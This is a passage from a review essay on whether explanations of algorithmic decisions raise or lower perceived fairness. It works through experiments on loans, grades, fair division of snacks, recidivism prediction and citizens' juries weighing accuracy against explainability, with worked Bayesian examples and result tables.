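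Transparency made a difference only in combination with both the task and the outcome. After a bad result, people who saw the task as mechanical thought the result was fairer than people who saw it as human did. The evidence was overwhelming with the technical explanation (a Bayes factor of about 13,000), strong with no explanation (53) and inconclusive with the balanced one (1.1). Perhaps people who think a person should hand out kindergarten places are especially annoyed when a rejection comes with a diagram of a neural network. There was a related three-way interaction for intention to use the system, but not for procedural fairness, trust or acceptance. Esch and colleagues had predicted that the kind of task would matter less with the balanced explanation, but not that this would depend on the outcome, so the finding needs to be replicated.

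Their experiment does not rule out every version of the curve. The balanced explanation was mostly a list of factors, and a list of factors alone made no significant difference in the loan experiment either. None of the explanations told people why they in particular had missed out. Participants also knew the decisions would not affect them, and a parent who needed the kindergarten place might read more carefully.

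### Whether too much detail overloads people

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* comes closer to testing the effect of length. This 2026 paper is about software that chooses its actions based on its goals and its beliefs about the situation. The researchers showed 104 people a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations of what the machines did. Another read contrastive explanations, which are shorter because they give only the reasons for choosing one action over a particular alternative. A third read no explanations.

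People trusted both machines about half a point more, on a five-point scale, after the short explanations than after the full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were also less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who had read no explanation. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or too complex. It is unlikely that the full explanations drew people's attention to a disappointing result, since the machines hadn't refused anybody anything.

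But readers of the full explanations were not significantly more likely to say there was too much detail, and in two scenarios participants preferred the full version when they could compare the two. If the extra text overloaded them, they didn't notice. A longer explanation also gives people more reasons to disagree with, which could lower their confidence even if they understand every word.

Too much detail can also raise trust. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They asked 83 people to judge eight of its predictions. One group saw the candidates' profiles, the predictions and a note on who had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts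 of each candidate's scores, and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was accurate but did not help people judge whether the model was fair.

Average trust on the researchers' scale rose from 16.8 in the first group to 20.1 in the second and 25.3 in the third. The third group also followed the model's prediction 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two. The first group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7, and the others rated it at 4.8, but answers about gender, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Correll and colleagues think the extra information soothed or numbed people. Someone who can't take in a page of charts may stop checking and assume that such a thorough system must be sound. Overload would then make the system seem better, whereas the curve requires it to make the system seem worse. The sample was small, and participants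 were judging other people's results, so they had less reason than Maria to look for faults.

### Separating a bad result from a surprising one

Kizilcec's disappointed learners had received a lower grade than they wanted and expected. Outcome favorability and expectation violation often go together, but an outcome can be unfavorable without violating expectations. Maria may apply for the loan without much hope, in which case a refusal would be unwelcome but wouldn't surprise her.

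In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, that the platform was testing an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Each worker guessed whether they would pass. The researchers then gave each worker a pass or a fail at random, so the result didn't depend on what the worker expected.

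Failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Half of the workers also saw error rates that differed greatly between groups, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, which lowered perceived fairness by 0.41 points compared with nearly equal error rates. Failing therefore had more than twice the effect of evidence that the algorithm was biased. It had the greatest effect on people without a bachelor's degree and barely changed the ratings of those with a postgraduate degree.

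Failing lowered workers' ratings whether they had expected to pass or fail, and the lowest ratings came from those who expected to fail and did. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people may have had a low opinion of such algorithms from the start. One woman over 54 thought her age and sex would count against her.

The researchers also varied transparency by telling workers either that the organisation published the algorithm's features, optimisation process and accuracy online or that it published nothing. Transparency made no significant difference overall, and it helped workers who had failed no more than those who had passed. It did make the biased error rates more damaging. But workers were only told that the information existed, so the study tested transparency and provides little evidence about the effect of reading an explanation.

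Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) varied expectations directly in a more recent experiment, reported in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* They recruited 227 people to use an invented dating site. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the site told users that it normally produced five "Top Picks" and then gave them two, five or ten. Each user received a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none.

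In the dating experiment, detailed explanations increased trust when people got two or ten matches, while concise ones worked better when they got the promised five. So surprise matters even when it is pleasant. Kizilcec could not test this because few of his learners had underrated their essays. But detail increased trust among people who got less than they expected, whereas in Kizilcec's experiment it reduced their trust. The groups in the dating experiment averaged only 25 people, and getting three fewer matches than promised is less upsetting than getting a poor grade. The dating site's detailed explanations were also about the algorithm, while Kizilcec's additional information was about grades.

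### When the result is somebody else's

The results change when people have nothing to gain or lose. Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2024), in *Who Made That Decision and Why?*, asked 3,068 people to judge one recommendation each about whether to hire a job candidate. The recommendation came from an AI system or a human expert, the candidate was above or below average, and the advice was to hire, not to hire, or neither. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw one of five kinds:

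- a similar case from the past;
- the results of an audit of the system;
- demographic facts about the data behind the system;
- the influence of each input on the result;
- the changes to the candidate's details that would have altered the result.

When the AI system made the recommendation, participants thought advice to hire was fairer than advice not to. The coefficient was 0.37 in an ordinal regression, whose coefficients can be compared with one another but are not points on the rating scale. The audit and the account of what would have changed the result each had a coefficient of about 0.45 compared with no explanation, so either one affected these onlookers' judgments of fairness at least as much as a favourable result did. The demographic facts did worst. When a human expert made the recommendation, none of the five explanations differed significantly from no explanation.

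Each participant saw at most one explanation, so the differences between the five explanations came from their kind and wording. A rule about the right amount of information would not have predicted these differences.

Participants also gave low ratings when the advice did not match the candidate, such as when the system rejected an above-average applicant or recommended a weak one. An onlooker also has expectations, but they are about what the candidate deserves. Someone who has just lost a job or a loan may find it harder to separate what they deserve from what they want.

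In a 2022 experiment by Shulner-Tal and colleagues, explanations affected perceived fairness after positive outcomes but hardly at all after negative ones. Kizilcec expects the reverse, that explanations matter to people who are disappointed and make little difference to everyone else.

### How far outcomes and expectations explain the curve

If Kizilcec's averages held in general, the shape of the curve would depend on how many people an organisation disappoints. Average trust at each level of transparency would be

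(share disappointed × their trust) + (share satisfied × their trust).

With 80% disappointed, average trust would follow the upside-down U, at 3.25 for low transparency, 3.72 for medium and 2.99 for high. With 20% disappointed, it would fall as transparency rose, from 3.95 to 3.70 to 3.67. Even if two banks sent the same letters, one that refused most applicants would find that there was a right amount of information, while one that approved most of them would find that any explanation lowered trust.

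Kizilcec suggests that expectation violation may explain why earlier studies of transparency disagreed, and this arithmetic shows how it could. But this explanation works only if the interaction between disappointment and transparency is real, and the later evidence for that is weak. In a sample nine times as large, Esch and colleagues found strong evidence against a similar interaction between outcomes and transparency. Wang and colleagues did not find one either. On the dating site, detail helped people who got less than they had expected.

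Outcomes and expectations explain much of how fair people think a system is, but much less about why more information would first help and then hurt. The raw grades are a more likely cause of the fall in trust in Kizilcec's experiment than the amount of text. An experiment could check this by giving some disappointed learners a long account of the procedure and others a short account with their raw grades. The long account should lower trust if the amount of information matters, but only the short one should if the raw grades are the cause.

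## The view that the effect depends on what the explanation reveals

If the raw grades caused the loss of trust in Kizilcec's course, the disappointed learners were reacting to what the explanation revealed, and its length hardly mattered. Some researchers apply the same idea to explanations in general, treating them as evidence about how someone reached a decision. In their view, people think better or worse of the decision depending on whether the explanation reveals a sensible criterion or something they object to.

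On this view, nobody can predict how Maria will react to an explanation without knowing how the bank decides. A full letter will probably make the decision seem fairer to her if the bank looked only at her debts and payment record, but it will give her a new grievance if the bank also counted her postcode against her.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Maria thinks there is a 0.6 probability that her lender is fair. She expects an explanation to expose an objectionable factor, such as her postcode, with probability 0.05 if the lender is fair and 0.5 if it is not. The overall probability that the factor appears is

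(0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23.

Fair lenders account for only 0.03 of that 0.23. If the factor appears, Maria's belief that her lender is fair falls to

0.03 / 0.23 ≈ 0.13.

The factor is absent with probability 0.77, and fair lenders account for 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 of that. A clean explanation therefore raises her belief to

0.57 / 0.77 ≈ 0.74.

Her average belief after the explanation, weighted by how likely each result is, comes to

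(0.23 × 0.13) + (0.77 × 0.74) ≈ 0.60,

which is where she started. The same thing happens with any other figures. If Maria expected the letter to improve her opinion of the lender on balance, she would already have a reason to think better of it before she opened the envelope.

Suppose Maria's expectations are also accurate, so that 60 of every 100 such lenders are fair and the factor turns up as often as she expects. Then information cannot raise average perceived fairness through evidence alone, but it can still change many minds. Of 100 borrowers like Maria, 77 would think somewhat better of their lender and 23 would think much worse of it.

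A yes-or-no question would not show this balance. If borrowers call a lender fair whenever they are at least 50% sure that it is, all of them say "fair" before the explanation and 77% do afterwards. If they need to be 70% sure, the share rises from zero to 77%. Two surveys could therefore find that the same letters had opposite effects.

The average also covers every lender that Maria might be dealing with, whereas an experiment usually involves one system that the researchers picked. In the German experiment by Henning and Langenbach, each refusal had an innocent cause, such as a full daycare centre, so unsurprisingly, giving the cause made the refusals seem fairer. If the official had been prejudiced and the letters equally clear, giving the cause could have made the refusals seem less fair.

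### What can move the average

People may start out too suspicious. If 80 of 100 lenders are fair but borrowers believe that only 60 are, the objectionable factor appears in 14% of letters instead of the 23% they expect, and their average belief that a lender is fair rises from 0.60 to about 0.65. If only 40 are fair, that belief falls to about 0.55. Undue suspicion of software could be one reason explanations improved perceived fairness more for automated decisions than for human ones in the German experiment.

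The decision-maker may also choose what to explain. Suppose every lender leaves the objectionable factor out of its letters. Borrowers who assume the letters are complete all move up to 0.74, including the customers of unfair lenders, while borrowers who know that lenders do this learn nothing from the letters and stay at 0.60. A lender's own explanation can therefore raise perceived fairness a good deal, but only among people who assume it is complete.

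Misunderstanding can raise or lower the average. Maria might see her postcode on a list and miss the note that the bank uses it only to check her address. People can also overlook a real problem, as many participants in the "trust junk" experiment apparently did when the researchers surrounded a racially biased prediction with charts.

Finally, people may value being told anything at all, so their ratings can rise even when their beliefs about the process do not change. The results from the German letters suggest this, since merely mentioning regulations raised ratings.

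### Dividing snacks by algorithm

In the 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks. They kept their shares, so they were judging decisions about themselves, although the most expensive items cost only about $5.

The algorithm came from Spliddit, a free website that computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University built for everyday problems such as splitting the rent. Each person spreads points over the items to show how much they want them. For each possible division, a person's total is the number of points they gave to the items they would receive. The algorithm looks for the division where these totals, multiplied together, give the largest product. Here is an invented group of three, with 1,000 points each.

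| | Chocolate | Crisps | Lemonade | Popcorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Ben | 400 | 50 | 550 | 0 |
| Cleo | 100 | 100 | 100 | 700 |

The product is largest if Ana gets the chocolate and crisps (900 points), Ben gets the lemonade (550) and Cleo gets the popcorn (700). Economists would call this division fair in several ways:

- It is envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's items. Ben values his lemonade at 550 points and Ana's two items at only 450. Formally, *v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*A*ₕ) for every two people *i* and *h*, where *v*ᵢ(*A*ₕ) is the value that *i* places on *h*'s items.
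- It is efficient, because no other division gives one person more without giving another less.
- Everyone gets at least their maximin share. This is the most a person could be sure of getting if they sorted the items into one pile per person and then chose last. Ana's is 100 points. Spliddit promises groups of three or more at least three-quarters of this share.

In groups of two, the site also aims for equitability, which means that both people place the same value on their own items. No algorithm can guarantee envy-freeness when items cannot be split, because two people may want the same chocolate bar. Lee and colleagues write that Spliddit's algorithm does guarantee it, but *Hide, Not Seek* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2022) describes the site's divisions as "envy-free up to one good", a weaker standard under which any envy would disappear if the envied person had one item fewer.

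None of the three properties in the list requires equal totals. If Ana gave her crisps to Ben, the totals would be 600, 600 and 700, which many people would call fairer. The algorithm rejects this division because Ana would lose 300 points while Ben gained only 50.

Participants rated the fairness of the result three times on a scale from 1 to 7. They first rated it after seeing only who got what. They rated it again after reading a step-by-step description of the fairness rules, followed by a table of everyone's points and items. Then each person could try out other divisions on screen, the group discussed whether to change the result, and everyone gave a final rating. The researchers split participants by whether their first rating was high (6 or 7) or lower. Below, the rows for everyone are averages weighted by the size of these two sets of participants.

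| What they rated | Who | First rating | After the explanation | After the chance to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | Rated it high at first (44) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share | Rated it lower at first (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share | Everyone (71) | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's result | Rated it high at first (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result | Rated it lower at first (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
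| Group's result | Everyone (71) | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanation changed the average ratings by only about a fifth to a quarter of a point, lowering them for people's own shares and raising them for the group's result. But satisfied people became less satisfied and dissatisfied people became more satisfied, much as in the example with Maria's lender. Part of this change would have happened without the explanation, since people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. It's hard to say how large that part is because the study had no comparison group that rated the result twice without an explanation.

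The interviews are better evidence that the content mattered. Participants said that the fairness rules alone did not make them trust the algorithm or see its results as fair. This finding is based on what they said, because the researchers took no rating between the rules and the table of points. However, the researchers cite an earlier study in which explaining the rules did not help either.

The table of points had much more effect. It showed some people that their suspicions were unfounded. One woman who received most of the items had wondered whether the other person gave them to her "because I was a woman", then saw that he had wanted only a few particular things. Others had felt sorry for someone with an unappealing item until they saw how many points that person had put on it.

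But the table also showed people things they disliked. Many objected that some members ended up with far more points than others. People who got their first choice often assumed that everyone else had too, and thought less of the result when they found out otherwise. Some saw that one member had put all their points on one or two items while others had spread theirs, and doubted that tactics should affect the result so much. One participant had no objection to the rule about maximising the product until he saw the uneven totals it could produce, and then said he would rather have narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest totals. Others accepted that the result was mathematically fair but missed human contact.

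These reactions suggest why explaining an abstract rule has so little effect on perceived fairness. Few people object to envy-freeness, but they find out whether they agree with it only when they see a result like Ana's 900 points to Ben's 550. Lee and colleagues interpret Kizilcec's experiment in the same way, treating his account of the procedure as an explanation of standards and the raw grades as an explanation of outcomes.

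The table also changed whom people blamed. Several participants blamed any unfairness on whoever had entered the points, and one said that "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". This raised perceived fairness, but it also meant that these participants didn't hold the algorithm's designers responsible for choosing a rule that not everyone agreed with.

The chance to adjust the result raised average ratings in every row, even though only 22% of the groups changed anything. Some people tried to improve on the algorithm's division, failed, and concluded that it was the best available. In the discussions, people learned why the others wanted things, and one was happy to give up an item that somebody else wanted for a flight. Among people who had been satisfied at the start, the last rating only made up for the drop the explanation had caused, while those who had been dissatisfied gave a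 last rating well above their first.

Participants always adjusted the division after the explanation and alongside a group discussion, so the experiment can't show the effect of adjusting alone. The numbers also hindered some discussions. In one group, a person with a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more. A third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall, the receiver became uncomfortable, and the group did not change the division.

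### Seeing and hiding other people's shares

Lee's table showed both who had received what and how much each person valued it. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately. They asked 150 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Some saw only their own share, others saw everyone's, and others also saw how much each pirate valued his own share and the participant's.

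People were more likely to find their share acceptable when they could see everyone's, but less likely when they could also see the other pirates' valuations. The first result is less certain than the second, because the people who saw only their own share judged a partly different set of divisions, including some deliberately poor ones. When Hosseini and colleagues instead asked whether people wanted to swap shares with another pirate, seeing the valuations made no significant difference. Still, the acceptability ratings fit the complaints in Lee's interviews, where people often objected more to the uneven totals than to the items.

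Someone who divides goods between people could use such results to decide what to conceal. In *Fair Division through Information Withholding*, Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) define a division as fair if people can hide some of their items so that nobody envies what is left in view. Suppose you value your share at $60 and your neighbour's at $80, but you can't see one of his items, which you would value at $30. You compare your $60 with the $50 you can see, so you don't envy him. Hosseini and colleagues found that, in practice, hiding a small number of items is enough.

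*Hide, Not Seek* tested whether people accept this. In the study, 360 people saw a series of treasure divisions and could keep their share or swap it for another pirate's. One group saw divisions that relied on hidden items where necessary. The other two groups saw every item, in divisions that met one of two versions of envy-freeness up to one good. People in the first group swapped 28% as often as one comparison group and 17% as often as the other. Even when another share was worth more to them, they swapped about a third as often as the comparison groups.

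Hosseini and colleagues conclude that withholding information promotes perceived fairness. This goes slightly beyond the data, because participants could keep a share without thinking it fair. Those who couldn't see everything may have preferred a known share to a gamble. The divisions also differed between groups, and some divisions in the first group hid nothing because they were already free of envy. Still, most participants kept their shares even though they had learned in a tutorial that other pirates might be hiding treasure. Similarly, borrowers who suspect that a bank's letter is incomplete may not discount it as fully as they should according to the worked example.

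Lee and colleagues foresaw this problem. Designers who know that transparency lowers perceived fairness among people who get poor outcomes can either treat those people better or show them less information.

### Explanations that expose racial bias

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied which kinds of explanation help people notice that a system is unfair. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to build software that predicted whether someone would commit another crime. They trained one version on the original records, which have a known racial bias, and another on records they had adjusted to reduce the bias. The adjustment changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero would mean no effect. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at about 67%.

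The researchers recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one version and one of four types of explanation. Everyone judged six predictions. In two of them, the defendant was so close to the dividing line that a different race would have reversed the prediction made from the original records. The table describes the explanations for one young Black defendant who the software predicted was likely to reoffend.

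| Type of explanation | What participants learned |
|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each attribute raises or lowers the predicted risk, in plus and minus signs: one plus for being African-American, four for being aged 18 to 29 |
| Demographic | How many people with each attribute reoffended in the past: 55% of African-Americans, 40% of Caucasians |
| Counterfactual | The prediction would have been different if the defendant had been Caucasian, or older than 39 |
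| Similar cases | The records contain ten people with identical attributes, and six of them reoffended |

The influence and demographic explanations describe the software or its data as a whole, and the other two explain a single prediction. Participants rated how fair the software's method was from 1 to 7. They rated the less biased version higher (p = 0.03) and the predictions that depended on race lower (p < 0.001), so on average their judgements followed real differences between the systems.

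Explanations of a single prediction made the cases in which race decided the prediction stand out more. The gap in ratings between these cases and the others was significantly larger with counterfactuals than with the influence explanation (p = 0.02). Readers of the influence explanation see a plus sign next to "African-American", whereas readers of a counterfactual learn that this defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white. Dodge and colleagues report no corresponding advantage for the influence and demographic explanations in exposing the bias of the software as a whole.

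Counterfactuals can also conceal bias. Changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction in only 23 of roughly a thousand test cases. In the rest, the counterfactual explanation would not have mentioned race, although the software used race in every prediction. If a bank with a similar model sent out counterfactuals, about one customer in fifty would have good reason to be outraged, while the others would see nothing wrong.

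Reactions also depended on people's values. About a third of the participants thought that using race to predict crime was fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the biased version as less fair. In terms of the worked example, these people think a fair system is about as likely to use race as an unfair one, so seeing race in an explanation gives them no reason to think the system is unfair. Counterfactuals that mentioned race lowered the ratings of people who objected to its use. People who already trusted machine learning to help with decisions thought the software was even fairer when they saw an explanation of the whole model.

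The explanation by similar cases tended to get the lowest ratings, though the difference was only marginally significant. One participant complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 other people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. But the software adds up weights for each attribute, and the researchers had searched the records for matches only to have cases to show participants. The participant was objecting to a method the software did not use, and this kind of misunderstanding can lower perceived fairness even when the system has no real fault.

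The experiment was small, with only about 20 people for each combination of software and explanation. The result about counterfactuals and race became significant only after the researchers took people's views on race into account, and they chose their statistical model by dropping terms that were not significant, which makes chance findings more likely. They also asked about views on race after the six judgements, so the explanations may have influenced the answers.

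That last weakness affects the whole view, because researchers who work out what people object to only after seeing the ratings can explain any result. They can say that the explanation revealed something good if ratings rose and something bad if ratings fell. In a proper test, researchers would ask people beforehand which factors they consider unfair and then predict who will react badly to which explanation. They would also include a group that gets no explanation. The experiment by Dodge and colleagues had no such group, so it shows which explanations helped people tell better predictions from worse ones but not whether explaining raised or lowered perceived fairness overall.

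### When a difference looks justified

Even a fact that sounds damning may not lower perceived fairness if people think there is a good reason for it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning, about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants rated the fairness of three options, for example 88% accuracy for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other.

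Without further information, people rated equal accuracy at the higher level as the fairest. When they learned that models trained separately on each race also differed by ten points in accuracy, they gave the highest average ratings to the option that kept the difference, apparently because they inferred that cancer was harder to detect in one group. This preference was clearest when the group with the less accurate results had supplied more of the training data, so a lack of data could not explain the lower accuracy. When that group had supplied less data, the differences between the ratings were not significant.

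Oddly, people rated 88% and 78% as at least as fair as 88% for everyone, which would harm nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged the options against the separate models as a baseline. Some may also have doubted that the better option was achievable. The sample is also unusual, since 380 people started the survey and the researchers kept only the 85 who finished it and passed the attention checks.

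By contrast, unequal error rates made an algorithm seem less fair in Wang and colleagues' experiment on the Masters qualification, where workers saw the error rates without being told why they differed. An organisation that publishes such figures would probably get a better reception if it also gave a good reason for the differences, though a convincing false reason might work just as well.

### Being told, and being told something unwelcome

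People can appreciate being given an explanation and still dislike what it reveals. Langer, König and Fitili (2017), in *Information as a double-edged sword*, found signs of both reactions in an experiment on job interviews. They asked 120 German students to imagine applying for a job and showed them a video of an applicant talking to a virtual interviewer. Half of the students had read only that a virtual character would conduct the interview. The others had also read that the program analyses facial expressions, gestures and voice, that it can infer personality traits from speech, and that it adapts to the applicant's behaviour.

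The students with more information felt better informed, found the procedure more transparent and thought the employer treated applicants more openly. They did not find the procedure significantly fairer (about 3.1 against 2.8 on a five-point scale), and they were no more convinced that the interview was related to the job. Both groups rated the employer's attractiveness at 2.8.

Langer and colleagues used a path model, like the one in the loan experiment, to find out why the employer's attractiveness had not changed. Information had a positive effect on it through two paths, feeling informed and open treatment, but not through transparency. The products of the coefficients along the two paths add up to

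(0.47 × 0.17) + (0.19 × 0.30) ≈ 0.14.

The direct effect of the information was −0.15, so the total was about −0.01. (Because of how the researchers coded the two groups, the difference between them in points is twice each effect.) Students seem to have appreciated the employer's openness but disliked, or at least begun to doubt, what they learned. Someone who knows only that an interviewer is virtual has little to argue with, but if they read that software will judge their personality from the pitch of their voice, they may well wonder whether that is possible.

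The direct effect could be a statistical artefact because the researchers randomly assigned the information but not the feeling of being treated openly. The negative path in the loan experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues could be an artefact for the same reason.

The students also read process information mixed with a brief justification, so they could have welcomed one part and disliked the other.

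## The view that people can reasonably accept a process too complex to explain

Maria might care less about the letter if she knew that the bank's decisions were usually right. Suppose the bank can choose between two systems. One gets 85 of every 100 applications right, and the bank can explain each decision to the applicant. The other gets 95 right, but it combines so many variables that nobody can explain its decisions. Before Maria knows her result, she could sensibly prefer the more accurate system, since it is less likely to refuse her by mistake.

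Some philosophers think it is reasonable to accept a decision system too complex to explain, and several studies have found that many people would. In most of these studies, participants said which system they would choose or how much an explanation mattered to them. Their answers are mainly evidence about acceptance, and are evidence about perceived fairness only when participants gave fairness as their reason.

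### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should give explanations even if this makes their decisions less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) that the organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the English population and paid each £500. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, talked in small groups and then voted anonymously on which of three systems to use in each of four settings.

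| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system (rules written by people) | Below human experts | Full | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | Equal to human experts | Partial | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| Deep learning (a large neural network) | Above human experts | None | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

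A full explanation meant that someone could always trace the system's reasoning from start to finish. With a partial one, people would know which variables mattered but not how they affected the decision. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and real systems may differ less in accuracy.

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. The jurors still voted for the unexplained system in medicine because they thought it would save lives, waste fewer kidneys and free doctors for other work. They also saw little use for an explanation. One pointed out that stroke patients don't usually ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis. Jurors in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won" and the order of the balls doesn't matter.

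The lottery comparison works for the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who stays on the waiting list has more reason to ask whether the draw was fair. One juror worried that the data would favour people already in better health. Other jurors asked who would be responsible if an unexplained diagnosis proved fatal, or feared that doctors would follow the machine even when it was wrong.

In recruitment, jurors wanted rejected candidates to learn something they could use in their next application. They cared less about accuracy because they doubted there was one best person for the job. In criminal justice, they hoped an explanation would help offenders change, and some thought the data too subjective for accuracy to mean much. Those who still preferred the unexplained system mentioned public safety and the bias of individual police officers.

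One juror called the unexplained system the fairest for kidney transplants because "it shortlists on organ suitability alone". In criminal justice, jurors thought explanations mattered more for fairness. People can therefore think a process they can't follow is fair because it is accurate, but they don't apply this standard in every setting.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Jurors who talk together for five days influence one another, so 36 votes carry less information than 36 separate interviews. In recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three. On medicine, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people with strokes, but on the other two topics they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, and not from anyone a system might wrongly reject. Van der Veer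 and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the votes.

Dermatology patients showed the opposite preference in a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, described in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026). They gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%), and about 42% said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached a decision. In such surveys, people choose between combinations of features, and the weight they give each feature depends on how much it varies among the options. If every system in the survey was fairly accurate, patients gave up little accuracy by choosing the explainable one. The jurors, by contrast, had to choose between a system that was worse than a human expert and one that was better.

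### Why high stakes pull both ways

In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors said it was at least fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would give one. At least ten jurors therefore gave up an explanation they valued. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*.

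In three of the studies, participants rated how important it was to be able to understand the AI in each of twenty uses, even if it was accurate. Ratings averaged about 3.7 out of 5 in representative samples from both countries. In the first study, the typical rating was 5 for parole reviews and 2 for software that organises photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person who did.

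People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce. To test whether these two factors were the cause, the researchers wrote four versions of each of five decisions, such as who gets a vaccine, a job or a standby seat on a flight. They then asked a different question, in which participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In the table, a minus sign means a shift towards accuracy. The first row is in points on a five-point scale and the other two are in slider units, so the size of the first result can't be compared with the others.

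| What people rated | People | Effect of high stakes | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of an explanation | 84 | +0.85 | +0.49 |
| Explanation against accuracy, each person seeing all four versions | 112 | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Explanation against accuracy, each person seeing one version | 1,344 | −0.28 | −0.15 |

High stakes made people value explanations more and also made them readier to sacrifice them. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because high stakes can raise the value of both things at once. With invented figures, suppose someone gives explanation a weight of 2 and accuracy a weight of 3 when little depends on the decision. When a great deal depends on it, the weights rise to 4 and 9. Asked how important an explanation is, this person gives an answer twice as high. But a unit of explanation used to be worth

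2 / 3 ≈ 0.67

units of accuracy, and is now worth only

4 / 9 ≈ 0.44.

Someone who needs a vaccine in an epidemic has more reason than usual to want to understand the decision about who gets one, but even more reason to want that decision to be right.

The preference for accuracy was modest. The test statistics imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of stakes and scarcity in the largest study extremely small, and scarcity no longer had a significant effect in a further experiment that made the contrast less obvious. The slider also favoured accuracy, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however good its explanations are. Someone who would never choose such an AI might still give up a few points of accuracy for a good explanation, but the slider could not measure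 how many. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which the researchers think may have made it more attractive.

People may also act differently from how they say they would. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment with software that recommended jokes. People who found the software opaque avoided its recommendations, even though they knew it outperformed humans.

### Choosing a system for other people

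The people affected by a system rarely choose it; an organisation such as a bank or hospital does. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to take the role of such an organisation, which European law calls the deployer. Each participant chose a system for one of four purposes: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The options were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and not transparent at all.

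Choices divided almost evenly among the three systems. People were more willing to give up transparency in medicine, where the odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high as in hiring or lending and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. The regression model implies that, among participants who read error rates and did not have to justify their choice, about 41% would pick the unexplained system for medicine and 27% would pick it for lending. For lending, about 39% would pick the fully transparent system, even though it makes five times as many mistakes.

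In both the juries and this experiment, people accepted opacity more readily in medicine, but the share who accepted it differed widely between the two. An eye disease is less urgent than a stroke, and participants spent about seven minutes on the whole task, whereas the jurors had five days. Context, wording and accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so people facing the same decision disagreed a great deal.

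Describing a system as "95% accurate" rather than "wrong in 5% of cases" did not significantly change which system people chose, but it raised their trust in the chosen system by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and their view of its competence by about as much. Telling people that they would have to justify their choice seemed to make them favour accuracy, but the effect depended on whether Hunsicker and colleagues counted participants who had missed that instruction, and they decided not to interpret it. No participant took the role of a borrower or a patient, so the experiment cannot show whether deployers choose differently from the people they make decisions about.

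### Reasons for accepting an unexplained decision

People who accept an unexplained decision because it is accurate must believe that it can be right or wrong. A patient either has had a stroke or has not, and a later scan may show which. The jurors doubted that recruitment has right answers like this. In lending, the bank can check whether the people it approved repaid, but it never finds out whether Maria, whom it refused, would have repaid, so any accuracy figure for refusals is partly guesswork.

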